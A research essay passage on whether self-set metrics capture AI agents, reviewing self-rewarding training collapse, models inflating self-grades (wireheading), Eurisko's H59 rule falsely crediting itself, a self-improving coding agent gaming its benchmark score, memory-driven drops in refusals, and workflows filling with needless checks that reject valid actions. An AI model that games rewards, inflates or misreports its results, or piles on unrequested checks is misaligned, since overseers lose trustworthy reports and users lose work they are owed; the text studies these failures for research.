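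An agent can save effort without being dishonest. For example, it might skip a tedious part of the job and say so in its report.

### A procedure for telling the explanations apart

An experimenter can separate these explanations by controlling what the agent knows and what it must give up to make a repair. Suppose a charity wants a program that merges two donor lists without losing anyone or writing to anyone twice.

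1. Elicit the aim. Before the work starts, the experimenter copies the session and asks the copy what the charity needs and what would make the result unacceptable. The working agent never sees these questions, so they can't influence it.
2. Let the agent write its metric. The agent writes the program and, say, 24 tests, and decides when it has finished.
3. Plant a fault that the metric misses. The experimenter changes the program so that it drops donors who have no email address, and confirms that all 24 tests still pass. The fault must violate something that the copy named as part of the aim.
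4. Reveal the gap neutrally. The experimenter tells the agent that three donors without email addresses are missing from the merged list and that all 24 tests pass. The message contains no instruction and no verdict.
5. Record the response. The agent may repair the program, revise its tests, do both or carry on. The experimenter also notes what its final report says about the missing donors.

When Cuadron and Gupta sent agents a single message that verification had failed, agents across ten models repaired 28 to 60 percent of the newly failing tests by the next request, compared with 8 to 30 percent when they received no message. So agents can fix a good deal of what their own tests miss. But the message reported the result of an outside check, and an agent that cared only about passing checks would respond to it too. Telling the agent a plain fact about missing donors avoids this problem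 because it gives the agent no new check to pass.

An agent may take even a neutral fact as a complaint, so some runs should include an equally neutral but harmless one, such as that the donors now appear in a different order. If the agent hurries to undo this change too, it may be reacting to any message rather than to the charity's aim.

To rule out inability, the experimenter makes another copy of the session as it stood just before the message. The experimenter directly instructs this copy to restore the missing donors and write a test for them. If it fails, the experimenter leaves that run out of the comparison.

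Two controls address the remaining explanations. The control for authorship is the comparison of self-set and outside metrics proposed earlier. Agents start a new session with identical files, and the only difference is whether they are told that they or the charity wrote the 24 tests. The control for effort varies the work needed to restore the donors, which takes a one-line correction in some runs and about forty separate edits in others.

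| Explanation | After the neutral message | If the charity supplied the tests | If repair costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot write a better test | Repairs the program, but the new test is weak | Little change | Little change |
| Misread the request | Treats the missing donors as intended until someone states the requirement | Carries on more often if the tests seem to define the request | Little change |
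| Trained habit | Returns to the work, but stops at passing tests again on the next task | Little change | Little change |
| Saves effort or misreports | Repairs the program if that is easy | Little change | Far fewer repairs |
| Application capture | Accepts that donors are missing, but cites the passing tests as success | Changes only if authorship affects how far the metric dominates | Little change |

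The table uses invented counts to show how to read the results. Suppose the experimenter runs three agents 90 times in each of four conditions. In every run, the agent's copies called the loss of donors unacceptable and could repair the fault when told to. Each count is the number of runs in which the agent carried on without restoring the donors.

| Invented agent | Own tests, easy repair | Own tests, costly repair | Charity's tests, easy repair | Charity's tests, costly repair |
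|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 18 | 14 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 40 | 4 | 38 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 31 | 33 |

Agent B is saving effort. It nearly always restores the donors when that is easy, but leaves them out in more than 40 percent of runs when it is not. Its final reports would show whether it admitted that donors were missing or dishonestly claimed that the list was complete.

Agent C carries on mainly when it believes that the charity wrote the tests. It may have inferred from them, perhaps reasonably, that the charity's aim doesn't require donors without email addresses. The experimenter could check by telling C that the charity wants every donor on the list. If C then restores the donors without email addresses, it had misread the request. If it still leaves them out and cites the charity's tests, the supplied metric may have captured it.

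Agent A is the best candidate for capture by its own tests. It carries on in about one run in six, and neither the effort of repair nor the stated author makes much difference. With 90 runs in each condition, chance would often produce a rise like the one from 15 to 18. If A's reports acknowledge the missing donors and cite the 24 passing tests as proof of success, application capture fits better than saving effort or misreading. A stubborn habit could still explain the behavior, so the experimenter should repeat the runs with a checklist in place of the tests. If A then carried on in only two or three runs out of 90, habit would be the better explanation.

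The 75 runs in which A restored the donors don't completely rule out capture, because restoring them didn't make any of A's own tests fail. A harder version of the experiment would make the metric and the aim conflict. For example, one of the 24 tests could require the merged list to have exactly as many rows as there are different email addresses, so that restoring the three donors would make it fail. If A then corrected the test, it would be judging its metric by the charity's aim, as controlled use requires. If it removed the donors again to make the test pass, that would be much stronger evidence that the metric dominates.

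## Does the metric dominate? Evidence from models trained on rewards they generate

In the donor experiment, the agent can read its test results and decide how to respond. A model that trains on a self-generated reward may never see its score. In that case, the metric can affect the model only by changing its weights, and those changes remain after the scoring stops.

Most models trained this way answer one question at a time and have no tools, so they are not full agents. But researchers can train two copies of the same model, one on its own scores and one on correct answers, to see what difference the metric makes. The coding studies had no comparison this clean.

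### How a model trains on its own scores

Each round of training has three steps.

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. The training procedure scores each answer, either by its agreement with the other answers or by asking the model to judge it.
3. The procedure updates the weights towards the answers that scored above average.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) was an early example. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) place it among methods that prompt a model to act as a judge and supply both the criteria and the scores. In those methods, the model typically produced a set of better and worse answers in one stage and learned to prefer the better ones in the next. Later methods score and update continuously.

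Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a very simple score. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, samples 32 answers to each mathematics problem and sets the reward for an answer y to

r(y) = 1 if y matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.

If 20 of the 32 answers are 17, those 20 receive a reward of 1 and the other 12 receive 0, whether or not 17 is correct. The method can work because the most common answer tends to be right more often than a single answer.

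### A right majority and a wrong one

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 45 percent of the time, the right answer 35 percent, and various other answers 20 percent. Each round of training multiplies the probability of the most common answer by e, about 2.72, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100 percent. This is one step of the natural policy gradient, an idealised form of reinforcement learning, with a learning rate of 1 and enough samples for the most likely answer to win every vote. Real training takes many more, much smaller steps.

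| Round | Answer that led at the start | Runner-up | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

The right answer is the model's second most common answer, so its probability falls from 35 percent to about 20, 9 and then 4 percent over three rounds. After k rounds, its probability is 0.35 / (0.45eᵏ + 0.55), which approaches zero as k grows. Over the same three rounds, agreement among the model's answers rises from 45 to 94 percent, so the reward increases every round.

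If the right answer had led at the start instead, the same table would show accuracy rising from 45 to 94 percent, with the reward unchanged.

Average accuracy across the training questions depends on how often the right answer leads. Suppose it leads on 70 of 100 questions, with the same percentages as before. The average then rises from 42 to 67 percent in three rounds, even though the model has almost stopped giving the right answer to the other 30 questions. Further rounds could bring the average close to 70 percent but no higher. If the right answer led on fewer than about 39 of the 100 questions, training would lower the average.

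### The collapse proof

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of the first case. They consider a model trained on one question, with a reward of 1 for the most common answer, as in Self-Rewarded Training. As training proceeds, the probability that the model gives the answer it initially found most likely converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up with a high reward and no chance of being right.

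In their proof, Zhang and colleagues track the logarithm of the leading answer's probability. Only the leading answer is rewarded, so every update raises this logarithm. It can't exceed 0, because a probability can't exceed 1. They conclude that the logarithm must converge to 0, which means that the probability converges to 1.

That last step is incomplete, because a probability can keep rising without approaching 100 percent. It could, for example, climb from 45 percent and level off at 60. The argument can be completed in the simplified setting that Zhang and colleagues use, where every possible answer has its own adjustable score. In that setting, an update raises the logarithm of the leading answer's probability, p, by at least about ηp(1 − p)², where η is the learning rate. If p levelled off below 1, these increases would not shrink towards zero, and the logarithm would eventually pass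 0, which is impossible.

The proof also assumes that the most likely answer wins every vote. With 32 samples and the starting percentages above, the right answer would win roughly a quarter of the early votes by chance, and a streak of these wins could make it the most likely answer. The result therefore describes where training tends to go, but a single training run can end differently.

More importantly, the proof treats each question separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. In the example with 100 questions, the model still had 67 percent accuracy after collapsing on each question. Shared weights make a worse outcome possible, because a model that gives the same answer to every question is also perfectly self-consistent.

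### Training on agreement

Shafayat and colleagues observed this worse outcome. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on three sets of competition-style problems and tested it on three others. For comparison, they also trained a version on the correct answers. On two of the training sets, MATH and AIME, the self-trained model at its peak did about as well as the version trained on correct answers. On all three training sets, its peak accuracy was roughly double its accuracy before training.

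The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 mostly harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training on correct answers, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed as the self-generated reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text and a final answer of 1. Training on correct answers kept improving the model past this point, so the collapse came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

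A similar collapse occurred on MATH when training continued past two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but not on MATH. The procedure's penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak to prevent the collapse.

The model didn't collapse when the researchers trained it on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. For nearly every problem, it settled on a single answer, as in the worked example, and its accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model soon agreed with itself on all 30 problems, which left training little to change. If all 32 answers to a problem earn the same reward, none scores above average, so the weights don't change. On a large set of hard problems, the model keeps disagreeing with itself, and giving the same answer to every problem may be an easier way to remove that disagreement than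 learning the mathematics.

Three changes helped on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** The researchers set aside 1 percent of the problems, about 174, with their correct answers. Accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same time as on the other tests, so it showed when to stop.
- **Fixing the labels.** They had the original model vote on every problem once, stored the results and trained on those. Performance was comparable to that of Self-Rewarded Training at its best, and training was much more stable.
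- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO avoided collapse for three passes through the data, even when the researchers chose the problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself.

The second change is the most informative about the metric. Many of the stored labels were presumably wrong, as the live votes were, but the model could no longer alter them. Answering 1 to everything would therefore earn a reward only where the stored label was 1. Nguyen worries about values that people can't adjust, whereas the trouble here came from a metric that changed with the model's answers.

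Zhang and colleagues tried to make the self-generated reward harder to satisfy by examining the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. After each step, they measured which of the sampled final answers was most likely under the model. In correct solutions, the most likely answer matched the solution's own final answer early and consistently. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the two matched at 82 percent of the steps in correct solutions and 24 percent in incorrect ones. The researchers rewarded this pattern and added a bonus for unusual reasoning. During training, the combined reward tracked correctness more steadily than majority voting did.

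With the new reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2 percent on a test of 500 mathematics problems, against 67.8 percent for majority voting, a gain of only two problems. The researchers trained for only one pass through the data, so it is unclear whether the model would learn to exploit this reward too if trained for longer.

### Keeping the right answer available

A different remedy rewards variety, so that the leading answer can't crowd out all the others. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong such a reward has to be. They call anything that keeps the model's answers spread out "exploration". In one version of their model, training rewards each answer by its share of the samples and also pulls all n possible answers towards equal probability with strength c. The outcome depends on c:

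- If c is below 1/n, the model almost always ends up committed to the answer that led at the start.
- If c is above n / (4(n − 1)), the model ends up giving every answer the same probability.
- In between, the starting probabilities decide which of these happens.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.28. Neither outcome would help with the question in the worked example. A weak pull leaves the wrong answer dominant, while a strong one lowers the right answer from 35 percent to 10. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking, so it can't correct a wrong majority.

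It can still keep the right answer among the samples, which matters because even a perfect checker can't pick out an answer that isn't there. In the worked example, a batch of 32 answers contains the right one almost every time at the start, about 70 percent of the time after three rounds, and 6 percent after six.

Hwang and Hwang tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a bonus for rare answers and using 500 mathematics problems. The bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers was correct, but single answers were less accurate than with ordinary majority-vote training. A developer who measured only single answers would therefore think the bonus had made the model worse, although it had preserved knowledge that ordinary training was erasing.

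### Training on the model's own judgment

Agreement is a crude stand-in for correctness, so a model might do better if it judged its answers directly. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. After Qwen3-4B-Base attempted a problem, it received the problem and its solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost exactly as it did in training with correct answers.

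When the researchers continued training well past this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others included a claim that it was the only logical conclusion. The model had learned to write text that made its own judgment more favourable.

Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, from a set of runs where the judge was a different model whose weights never changed, so self-judgment wasn't the essential problem. A panel of the model itself and three fixed judges didn't prevent the collapse either, because the model found phrases that most of them accepted. Fixed labels had stabilised Self-Rewarded Training, but a model can still learn to produce wrong answers that a fixed judge accepts. In all these failures, the model could raise its score in ways other than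 answering correctly.

Giving the judge a few correct answers made a large difference. For a fraction of the problems, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the judge's instructions before asking whether the solution was correct. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training when they did this for 10 percent of the problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1 percent.

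They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm may also help explain why so few known answers are enough. The reward is about −0.1 when a judge without the correct answer gives "Yes" a probability of 90 percent, but about −6.9 when a judge with the correct answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1 percent for a wrong solution. A stock phrase that gains a little on most problems can therefore lose far more on a few, and the model can't distinguish those few problems from the rest when it writes its solution.

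Both this remedy and early stopping need some correct answers from outside the model. In these experiments, agreement and self-judgment alone never showed that accuracy had begun to fall.

### Training on the model's own grade

In the most direct arrangement, the model sets its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had models complete a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. "Wireheading" means interfering with the measurement of reward instead of doing what the reward is for. The term comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes.

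Africa and Ting first prove that wireheading is the best policy if it always earns the maximum reward and honest work can't. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.8 per round, while claiming a perfect grade always earns 1. A round of honest work then earns at least 0.2 less, and later rounds can't make up the difference, because a model that always claims a perfect grade already earns the maximum in each of them.

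They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the first, an outside measure set the reward and the model gave no grade. In the second, the model graded itself but the outside measure still set the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from whether the grade set the reward.

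The effect was largest when the task was to summarise a news article in one sentence. The outside measure compared the words in the model's summary with those in a reference summary. When Llama's grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but its score on the outside measure stayed at about 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward, both were about 0.20.

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average score on the outside measure. The models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grade did not set the reward, and by about 0.92 when it did. Control over the reward accounts for the 0.37 difference, which can include worse summaries as well as higher grades. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where the right answer is clearer, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade set the reward.

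Low scores on the outside measure are less surprising here than in the other studies. Once a model gives every summary a perfect grade, training no longer favours good summaries over bad ones. The result is strong evidence that training a model on its own grades is unsafe, but weaker evidence that the model has learned to work against the task.

### Where the domination lies

In the failed runs, behaviour followed the metric wherever it diverged from correctness. The coding studies gave less clear evidence. However, the designers had made the metric the training objective, or nearly so, and an algorithm that maximizes a score will follow it without any weakness on the model's part. Nguyen's third condition concerns the agent's practical reasoning, and a metric can dominate a system's training without entering its reasoning.

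The collapse in Self-Rewarded Training illustrates the difference. While writing an answer, the model could not see its reward or the other 31 answers. By the end, it was writing incoherent text followed by the number 1. A Fitbit wearer who skips the opera is still reasoning about what to do, and steps dominate that reasoning. The collapsed model was no longer reasoning about the problem, so there was little reasoning for a metric to dominate.

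The model trained on its own judgment is a better candidate for a case where the metric dominates. It still wrote solutions, but it filled them with claims that they were correct. The model may have planned these claims to satisfy the judge, which would mean it was reasoning about the metric, or training may only have made certain phrases more likely. We can't tell which from the solutions, because they would look the same either way.

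Dominance in Nguyen's sense also requires some sign that the metric and the aim have diverged. Majority voting gave the model no such sign because the process didn't include the correct answers. When Rentschler and Roberts supplied a few correct answers, the model mostly stayed accurate. But those answers changed the rewards, so the model was still following its rewards. A better test would give the trained model evidence that an answer it usually gives is wrong, then see how it responds when no reward depends on its response.

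### Who set the metric

These metrics are more external than the unit tests in the table case, because the designers chose the rule and built it into the training, while the model supplied only the answers. Under the rule, the most common answer counts as correct, which is a simple, explicit substitute for correctness. The rule stayed the same throughout, although the answers it rewarded changed.

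Another of Rentschler and Roberts' experiments shows how much the designers' choice matters. They trained models on problems with the correct answer attached, then tested them with a random answer attached instead. Models trained to match the correct answer, or to judge themselves on the question "Is the answer correct?", tended to justify whatever answer they received. For another self-judging model, the researchers changed only the question, asking whether its solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even one that did not match the correct answer. That model solved over 80 percent of the test problems despite the misleading answers.

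The self-grading condition comes closest to a self-set metric because the model chose both its work and the grade. But Africa and Ting decided that the grade would be the reward. A model that fully set its own metric would have chosen that rule or at least had a way to reject it, as an agent that writes tests does.

### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

One view is that reward shapes a model without becoming something the model wants. An update can make an answer more likely without the model representing the reward, just as an animal can spit out a bitter berry without thinking about survival. On this view, the model that always answers 1 has a simple habit, and saying that it wants agreement adds nothing to the explanation and wrongly suggests that it would seek agreement another way if the habit stopped working.

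Mistral's results fit this view. On single-digit arithmetic, it inflated its grades but still got about 75 percent of the answers right, even though its reward depended only on the grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat correct answers and high grades as two sources of reward. But correct answers could have raised Mistral's reward only indirectly, while it still graded them more generously than wrong ones. A simpler possibility is that Mistral could already add, and training on grades did little to change that.

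The main reply is that representing the reward can help a model earn it. A fixed trick was enough in these studies because the same trick worked everywhere. If developers instead trained a model on thousands of tasks, some scored by votes, some by judges and some by tests, no single phrase or answer would succeed on all of them. A model that worked out how each task was scored, and did whatever would score well, would earn more reward than one that relied on a collection of habits. Training could therefore favour a model that aims at high scores, even though no single update requires such an aim.

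The reply is plausible for large models with varied training, but these experiments don't support it. The trained models had at most about 14 billion weights, each run used one scoring rule, and simple habits could explain what the models did. Africa and Ting raise the related possibility that a model with a better understanding of its situation might inflate its grades, even when they don't affect its reward, to influence whether people trust or deploy it. Such a model would have a goal, but the grade would only be a means to it.

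Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "goal". According to Butlin, the right training history is enough for a model to have a goal. Someone who accepts this could grant that high agreement is a model's goal but still deny that it has captured the model, because such a goal need not enter the model's reasoning.

An experimenter could look for the more demanding kind of goal by changing how answers are scored once training ends. They would take the self-judging model at the point where its accuracy has just begun to fall and tell it, before it solves new problems, that a program will compare its final number with an answer key and that nobody will read the explanation. A model that aims to score well should stop claiming that its answer is correct and take more care with the arithmetic, while a model with only a habit should keep making the claims. The experimenter would also need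 to give the original model the same message, to see how much of any change comes from following instructions.

### Whether training displaced an earlier aim

These models could solve many of the problems before training on their own scores, and some of them later lost much of that ability. That loss is serious, but it doesn't show that the models' aims changed, just as someone who forgets their French may still care about it. To show that the metric displaced an aim, researchers would need evidence that the model was trying to get the right answer before this training, and none of the studies looked for it.

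Several of the models were base models, which are trained to continue text and have had little or no further training as assistants. A base model that completes a proof may be writing what the surrounding text makes likely, with no preference for truth over error. Zhang and colleagues used models that had already learned to follow instructions, which are somewhat more likely to have had an aim before they were trained on their own rewards.

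When Qwen3-4B-Base judged its own answers, it made little difference whether the judge was updated along with the model or kept as it was before training. Rentschler and Roberts take this as a sign that training hardly affected the model's ability to judge. If so, the model may have kept its standard of correctness while learning to produce solutions that exploited that standard's weaknesses, which would resemble application capture. But the model may have used that standard only when asked to judge answers, and never to guide its solutions.

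Questions with no answer would be a better test. Suppose a problem asks how long a train journey takes but leaves out the distance. A model that is trying to be right should say that the question can't be answered rather than invent a number. Under Self-Rewarded Training, that reply can never earn a reward, because the vote counts only responses that end in a definite answer. An experimenter could ask many such questions before and after training the model on ordinary problems. If the original model usually pointed out the missing distance, even when told to give a number, it would have shown some concern for being right that didn't depend on how the question was asked. If the trained model still noticed that the distance was missing but gave a number anyway, the metric would have displaced that concern, since the model could still spot the problem.

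## Does the metric dominate? Evidence from agents that carry criteria between sessions

An agent with persistent memory can store a criterion in plain text, then follow, question or delete it in a later session. This makes it easier to see whether the criterion governs the agent's reasoning than when training has built it into the weights. A rough judgment made in one session can also shape later work that the agent didn't know about at the time.

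### How an agent keeps learning after deployment

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes a repeating cycle. The agent carries out a task, then uses the record of its actions and some feedback to propose a change to itself. The system accepts or discards the change, and an accepted change affects how the agent does later tasks.

The change can take several forms. The agent may save an account of how it solved a problem, which the harness retrieves when a similar problem comes up. It may write a tool, a small program it can run again. It may rewrite its workflow, the order of steps and checks it follows. Or it may retrain its model on attempts it judged successful.

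Success on a task is poor evidence that the lesson drawn from it is sound. Zhou and colleagues point out that a successful repair can leave an overgeneralised memory, and that a failed attempt can contain a useful diagnosis. Suppose an agent gets a website working by restarting the server and saves the rule "restart the server when pages fail to load". The next failure may come from a full disk, which a restart won't fix.

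*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) distinguishes rules that guide an agent's work from rules that govern how the agent changes. An instruction to run tests before submitting code guides the work. A rule for choosing which past attempts to train on governs how the agent changes, so it affects everything the agent learns from then on. A rule saved in memory can switch between these roles without anyone rewriting it.

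### One criterion over three sessions

An invented example shows how this could happen.

1. **First session.** A museum asks an agent to improve its online catalogue so that visitors can find objects without knowing their official names. The agent writes twelve sample searches. One is "grandfather clock", which should bring up an object catalogued as a longcase clock. Once all twelve work, the agent saves a note: "Catalogue search works when all 12 sample searches pass."
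2. **Second session.** The museum asks the agent to add 3,000 photographs. The agent loads the note and tries two ways of importing them. The first copies the curators' descriptions unchanged, and all twelve searches pass. The second adds everyday words to each description. A photograph of a clock now appears above the longcase clock, so one search fails. The agent uses the first method and saves both, with scores of 12 and 11.
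3. **Third session.** The memory is nearly full, and the harness tells the agent to keep the methods that worked best. The agent keeps the first and deletes the second. The museum's original request is no longer in its context.

A visitor who types "wedding dress" now misses a photograph described as "bridal gown", and future imports will have the same fault. The twelve searches were a reasonable check on one job in the first session, but by the third they determine what the agent remembers. The agent never chose to neglect visitors, and in the third session it had only two scores to judge by. It also received the note ready-made from an earlier session, so the note is arguably external in Nguyen's sense.

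### Eurisko's worth scores

Programs scored and kept their own rules long before language models. Around 1980, Douglas Lenat was developing Eurisko, a program that searched for new ideas in fields such as number theory, circuit design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* that the program stored each concept with a "worth" between 0 and 1000. The worth of an energy gun in the war game started at 500 and fell to 100, because simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to resist it.

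Eurisko's rules of thumb were concepts too, so the program could write new ones and score them by how useful they had been. Other things being equal, it chose rules with higher scores, so a rule's score affected how the program worked from then on.

One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote, called H59, soon had nearly the highest possible worth. At first Lenat couldn't see what the rule was doing so well. He monitored it and found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the rule did nothing useful. The fault was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

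Eurisko set only part of this metric. Lenat gave rules a worth score and decided what it should reflect and how the program should update it. Eurisko wrote the rule H59 and adjusted its score, and H59 falsified the record of discoveries on which the score depended. This is clearly reward hacking, but it is a poor example of value capture because nothing suggests that Eurisko had a fuller idea of a good discovery for the score to displace. Lenat did have such an idea, and according to Johnson, he ran the program overnight and read the results in the morning, encouraging promising conjectures and weeding out mistakes.

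Eurisko could correct some bad rules on its own. It once loosened a rule called H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in the test for when the rule might apply. The new version passed this test much more often but turned out to be relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It gave each of these only some chance of being followed, recorded how they performed, and made two of them permanent, one in a modified form. In this case, the program could compare the test's results with what happened when the rule ran, whereas H59 had corrupted the record needed for such a comparison.

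### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It tests each new version on coding benchmarks and builds later versions from an archive of earlier ones. Its developers reported that it had improved a score without fixing the fault the score was meant to track.

The agent wrote its own modifications, but the developers chose the fault, the score and the benchmarks. The metric was therefore largely given to the agent, though the agent had unusual freedom in how to satisfy it. As with Eurisko, an improved score could help a bad change survive into later versions. The developers' finding shows that the score no longer tracked the fault, but we would need to know how the agent understood its task to say that the score had displaced an aim.

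### Four ways for an agent to go wrong

The most direct evidence on memory comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied agents that change themselves by retraining, saving memories, making tools or revising their workflow, and found less safe behaviour in each case.

| What changes | What the agents did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained on data or tasks they generated themselves | Safety scores fell in every model trained on its own data |
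| Memory | Saved strategies over three rounds of fixing software | Refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent |
| Tools | Wrote a tool for one task and reused it on another | On average, 65.5 percent of second tasks were unsafe |
| Workflow | Revised the steps for writing code over 20 rounds | Refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent |

The memory result in the table came from an agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The share of harmful requests that it successfully carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Its weights stayed the same, so the saved strategies, or their mere presence in the context, must account for the change. But the drop in refusals doesn't show that the agent had adopted a new standard of success, because a long set of coding tips might make any request look like routine programming. Giving the agent equally long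 notes on an unrelated subject would help separate these explanations.

A second memory experiment is closer to the museum example. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the history favoured calm reassurance, and the agent's only response to a patient who had been shot was advice to breathe deeply.

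Seven models took part, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the histories of what had been rewarded before in their context, they gave responses that harmed the interests of the user or someone else in 71.8 percent of cases on average. Without the histories, they gave no such responses to the same requests. Because it includes this baseline, the evidence is stronger than what most of the coding studies provide.

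However, the researchers wrote the histories, so the agents hadn't set these metrics themselves. Some of the agents may have drawn a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence. A new employee who reads that every refund earned praise might decide that the company wants staff to be generous. This explanation is much weaker in the case of the patient with a gunshot wound, because no plausible reading of a medical assistant's job makes reassurance an adequate response.

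Shao and colleagues then told the models that the memories were only for reference and that they had to decide independently. The average rate of harmful responses fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. Some agents had evidently been giving the memories more authority than they would on reflection. The remaining failures are harder to interpret, because the instruction didn't restate what the user or the company needed, and an agent could decide independently and still be wrong about that.

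### A rule that the agent formed for itself

In a longer simulation, the agent did form its own rule. Shao and colleagues had a customer service agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, deal with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the logs from rounds 50 to 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

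Customers gave the ratings, but the agent itself linked refunds to ratings and kept that link in memory for later conversations. Of the results on persistent memory here, this is the closest to a self-set criterion taking over. The test was so small that one changed response would move the rate by ten percentage points. We also don't know whether the agent still understood that some refunds were unjustified. It may have understood this and granted them anyway for the expected rating, in which case the rule had overridden its aim, or it may have misunderstood the aim and concluded that the company wanted high ratings above all.

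A tool can carry a criterion too. In another of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a program to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list of what counted as personal, such as names and telephone numbers. The agent later used the program on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The list was an explicit, simplified version of privacy, and the agent applied it unchanged in a setting it didn't fit. But the agent would have made the same mistake if it had simply not thought about ages and postcodes. To tell value capture from an oversight, someone would have to ask the agent whether a patient's age and postcode could reveal who they were, then see whether it changed the list.

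Most of the tool failures need no such explanation. In one type of case, an agent wrote a program to unpack a compressed archive and later used it on an archive built to place files outside the intended folder. Unpacking the first archive would not have revealed the danger. In some of the unsafe second tasks, the saved tool was sound, but the agent used it without a necessary check.

The revised workflow generated three answers to each request and used a criterion to select one, which improved performance on ordinary coding problems. When the request was for malicious software, the selection step sometimes made the result more harmful by favouring the more detailed answer, such as one that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. The workflow had acquired this step because it raised the score on a coding benchmark that the researchers supplied.

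### Later evidence

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) returned to these risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They found that agents still took shortcuts learned from memory and reused unsafe tools at rates too high to ignore, and that safety reminders gave only superficial protection. These findings make it less likely that the first results came from a weakness specific to older models. However, the report isn't an independent replication, because it comes from the same laboratory and some researchers worked on both studies.

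Liu and colleagues also monitored agents on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and read each other's messages. They suggest that absorbing what the community wrote may not have made these agents less safe. The harm therefore seems to depend on what an agent takes in and how it uses that material, rather than on accumulation alone.

Agents can also become less capable as they change. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, call this "capability erosion", which they define as a rise in an agent's errors on old tasks after it adapts to new ones. In one experiment, they built a workflow for simple customer service tasks at an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A language model then repeatedly rewrote the workflow in response to failures on harder tasks.

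With GPT-5.1 doing the rewriting, the final workflow completed 41.8 percent of the simple tasks. A second version, produced under the researchers' instructions to preserve the original workflow's objectives and safeguards, completed 52.8 percent. These figures compare two ways of changing the workflow, so they don't show how much ability either version lost relative to the original. The first version also did worse on the hard tasks it had been adapting to, completing 23.9 percent against the second version's 33.4 percent.

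The agent's workflow had filled up with extra checks. Each was a reasonable response to a failure on a hard task, but Yu and colleagues found that together they could reject valid but slightly unusual actions and end a task that the agent could have finished. For example, a check added after one badly formatted booking might later block a correct booking that writes the date another way. These checks are explicit criteria that the system wrote for itself, and they remained after the problems that prompted them were gone. But the model that rewrote the workflow was shown only failures on hard tasks, so it may have had no reason to account for the simple ones.

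Much of this erosion can happen without any criterion taking over. Yu and colleagues derive a formula for a small change to an agent that is already doing as well as it can on its old tasks. If g is the direction that makes the new task's loss rise fastest, and the update moves a distance set by η the opposite way, the loss on old tasks rises by about

(η²/2) gᵀHg

where H describes how sharply that loss rises in each direction. Suppose an agent has two adjustable settings, and its old tasks depend only on the second, with a sensitivity of 4. Let η be 0.1. An update with g = (3, 1) raises the old loss by 0.02, while one with g = (1, 3) raises it by 0.18. The two updates are the same size, but the second does nine times the damage because it mostly changes the setting that the old tasks need.

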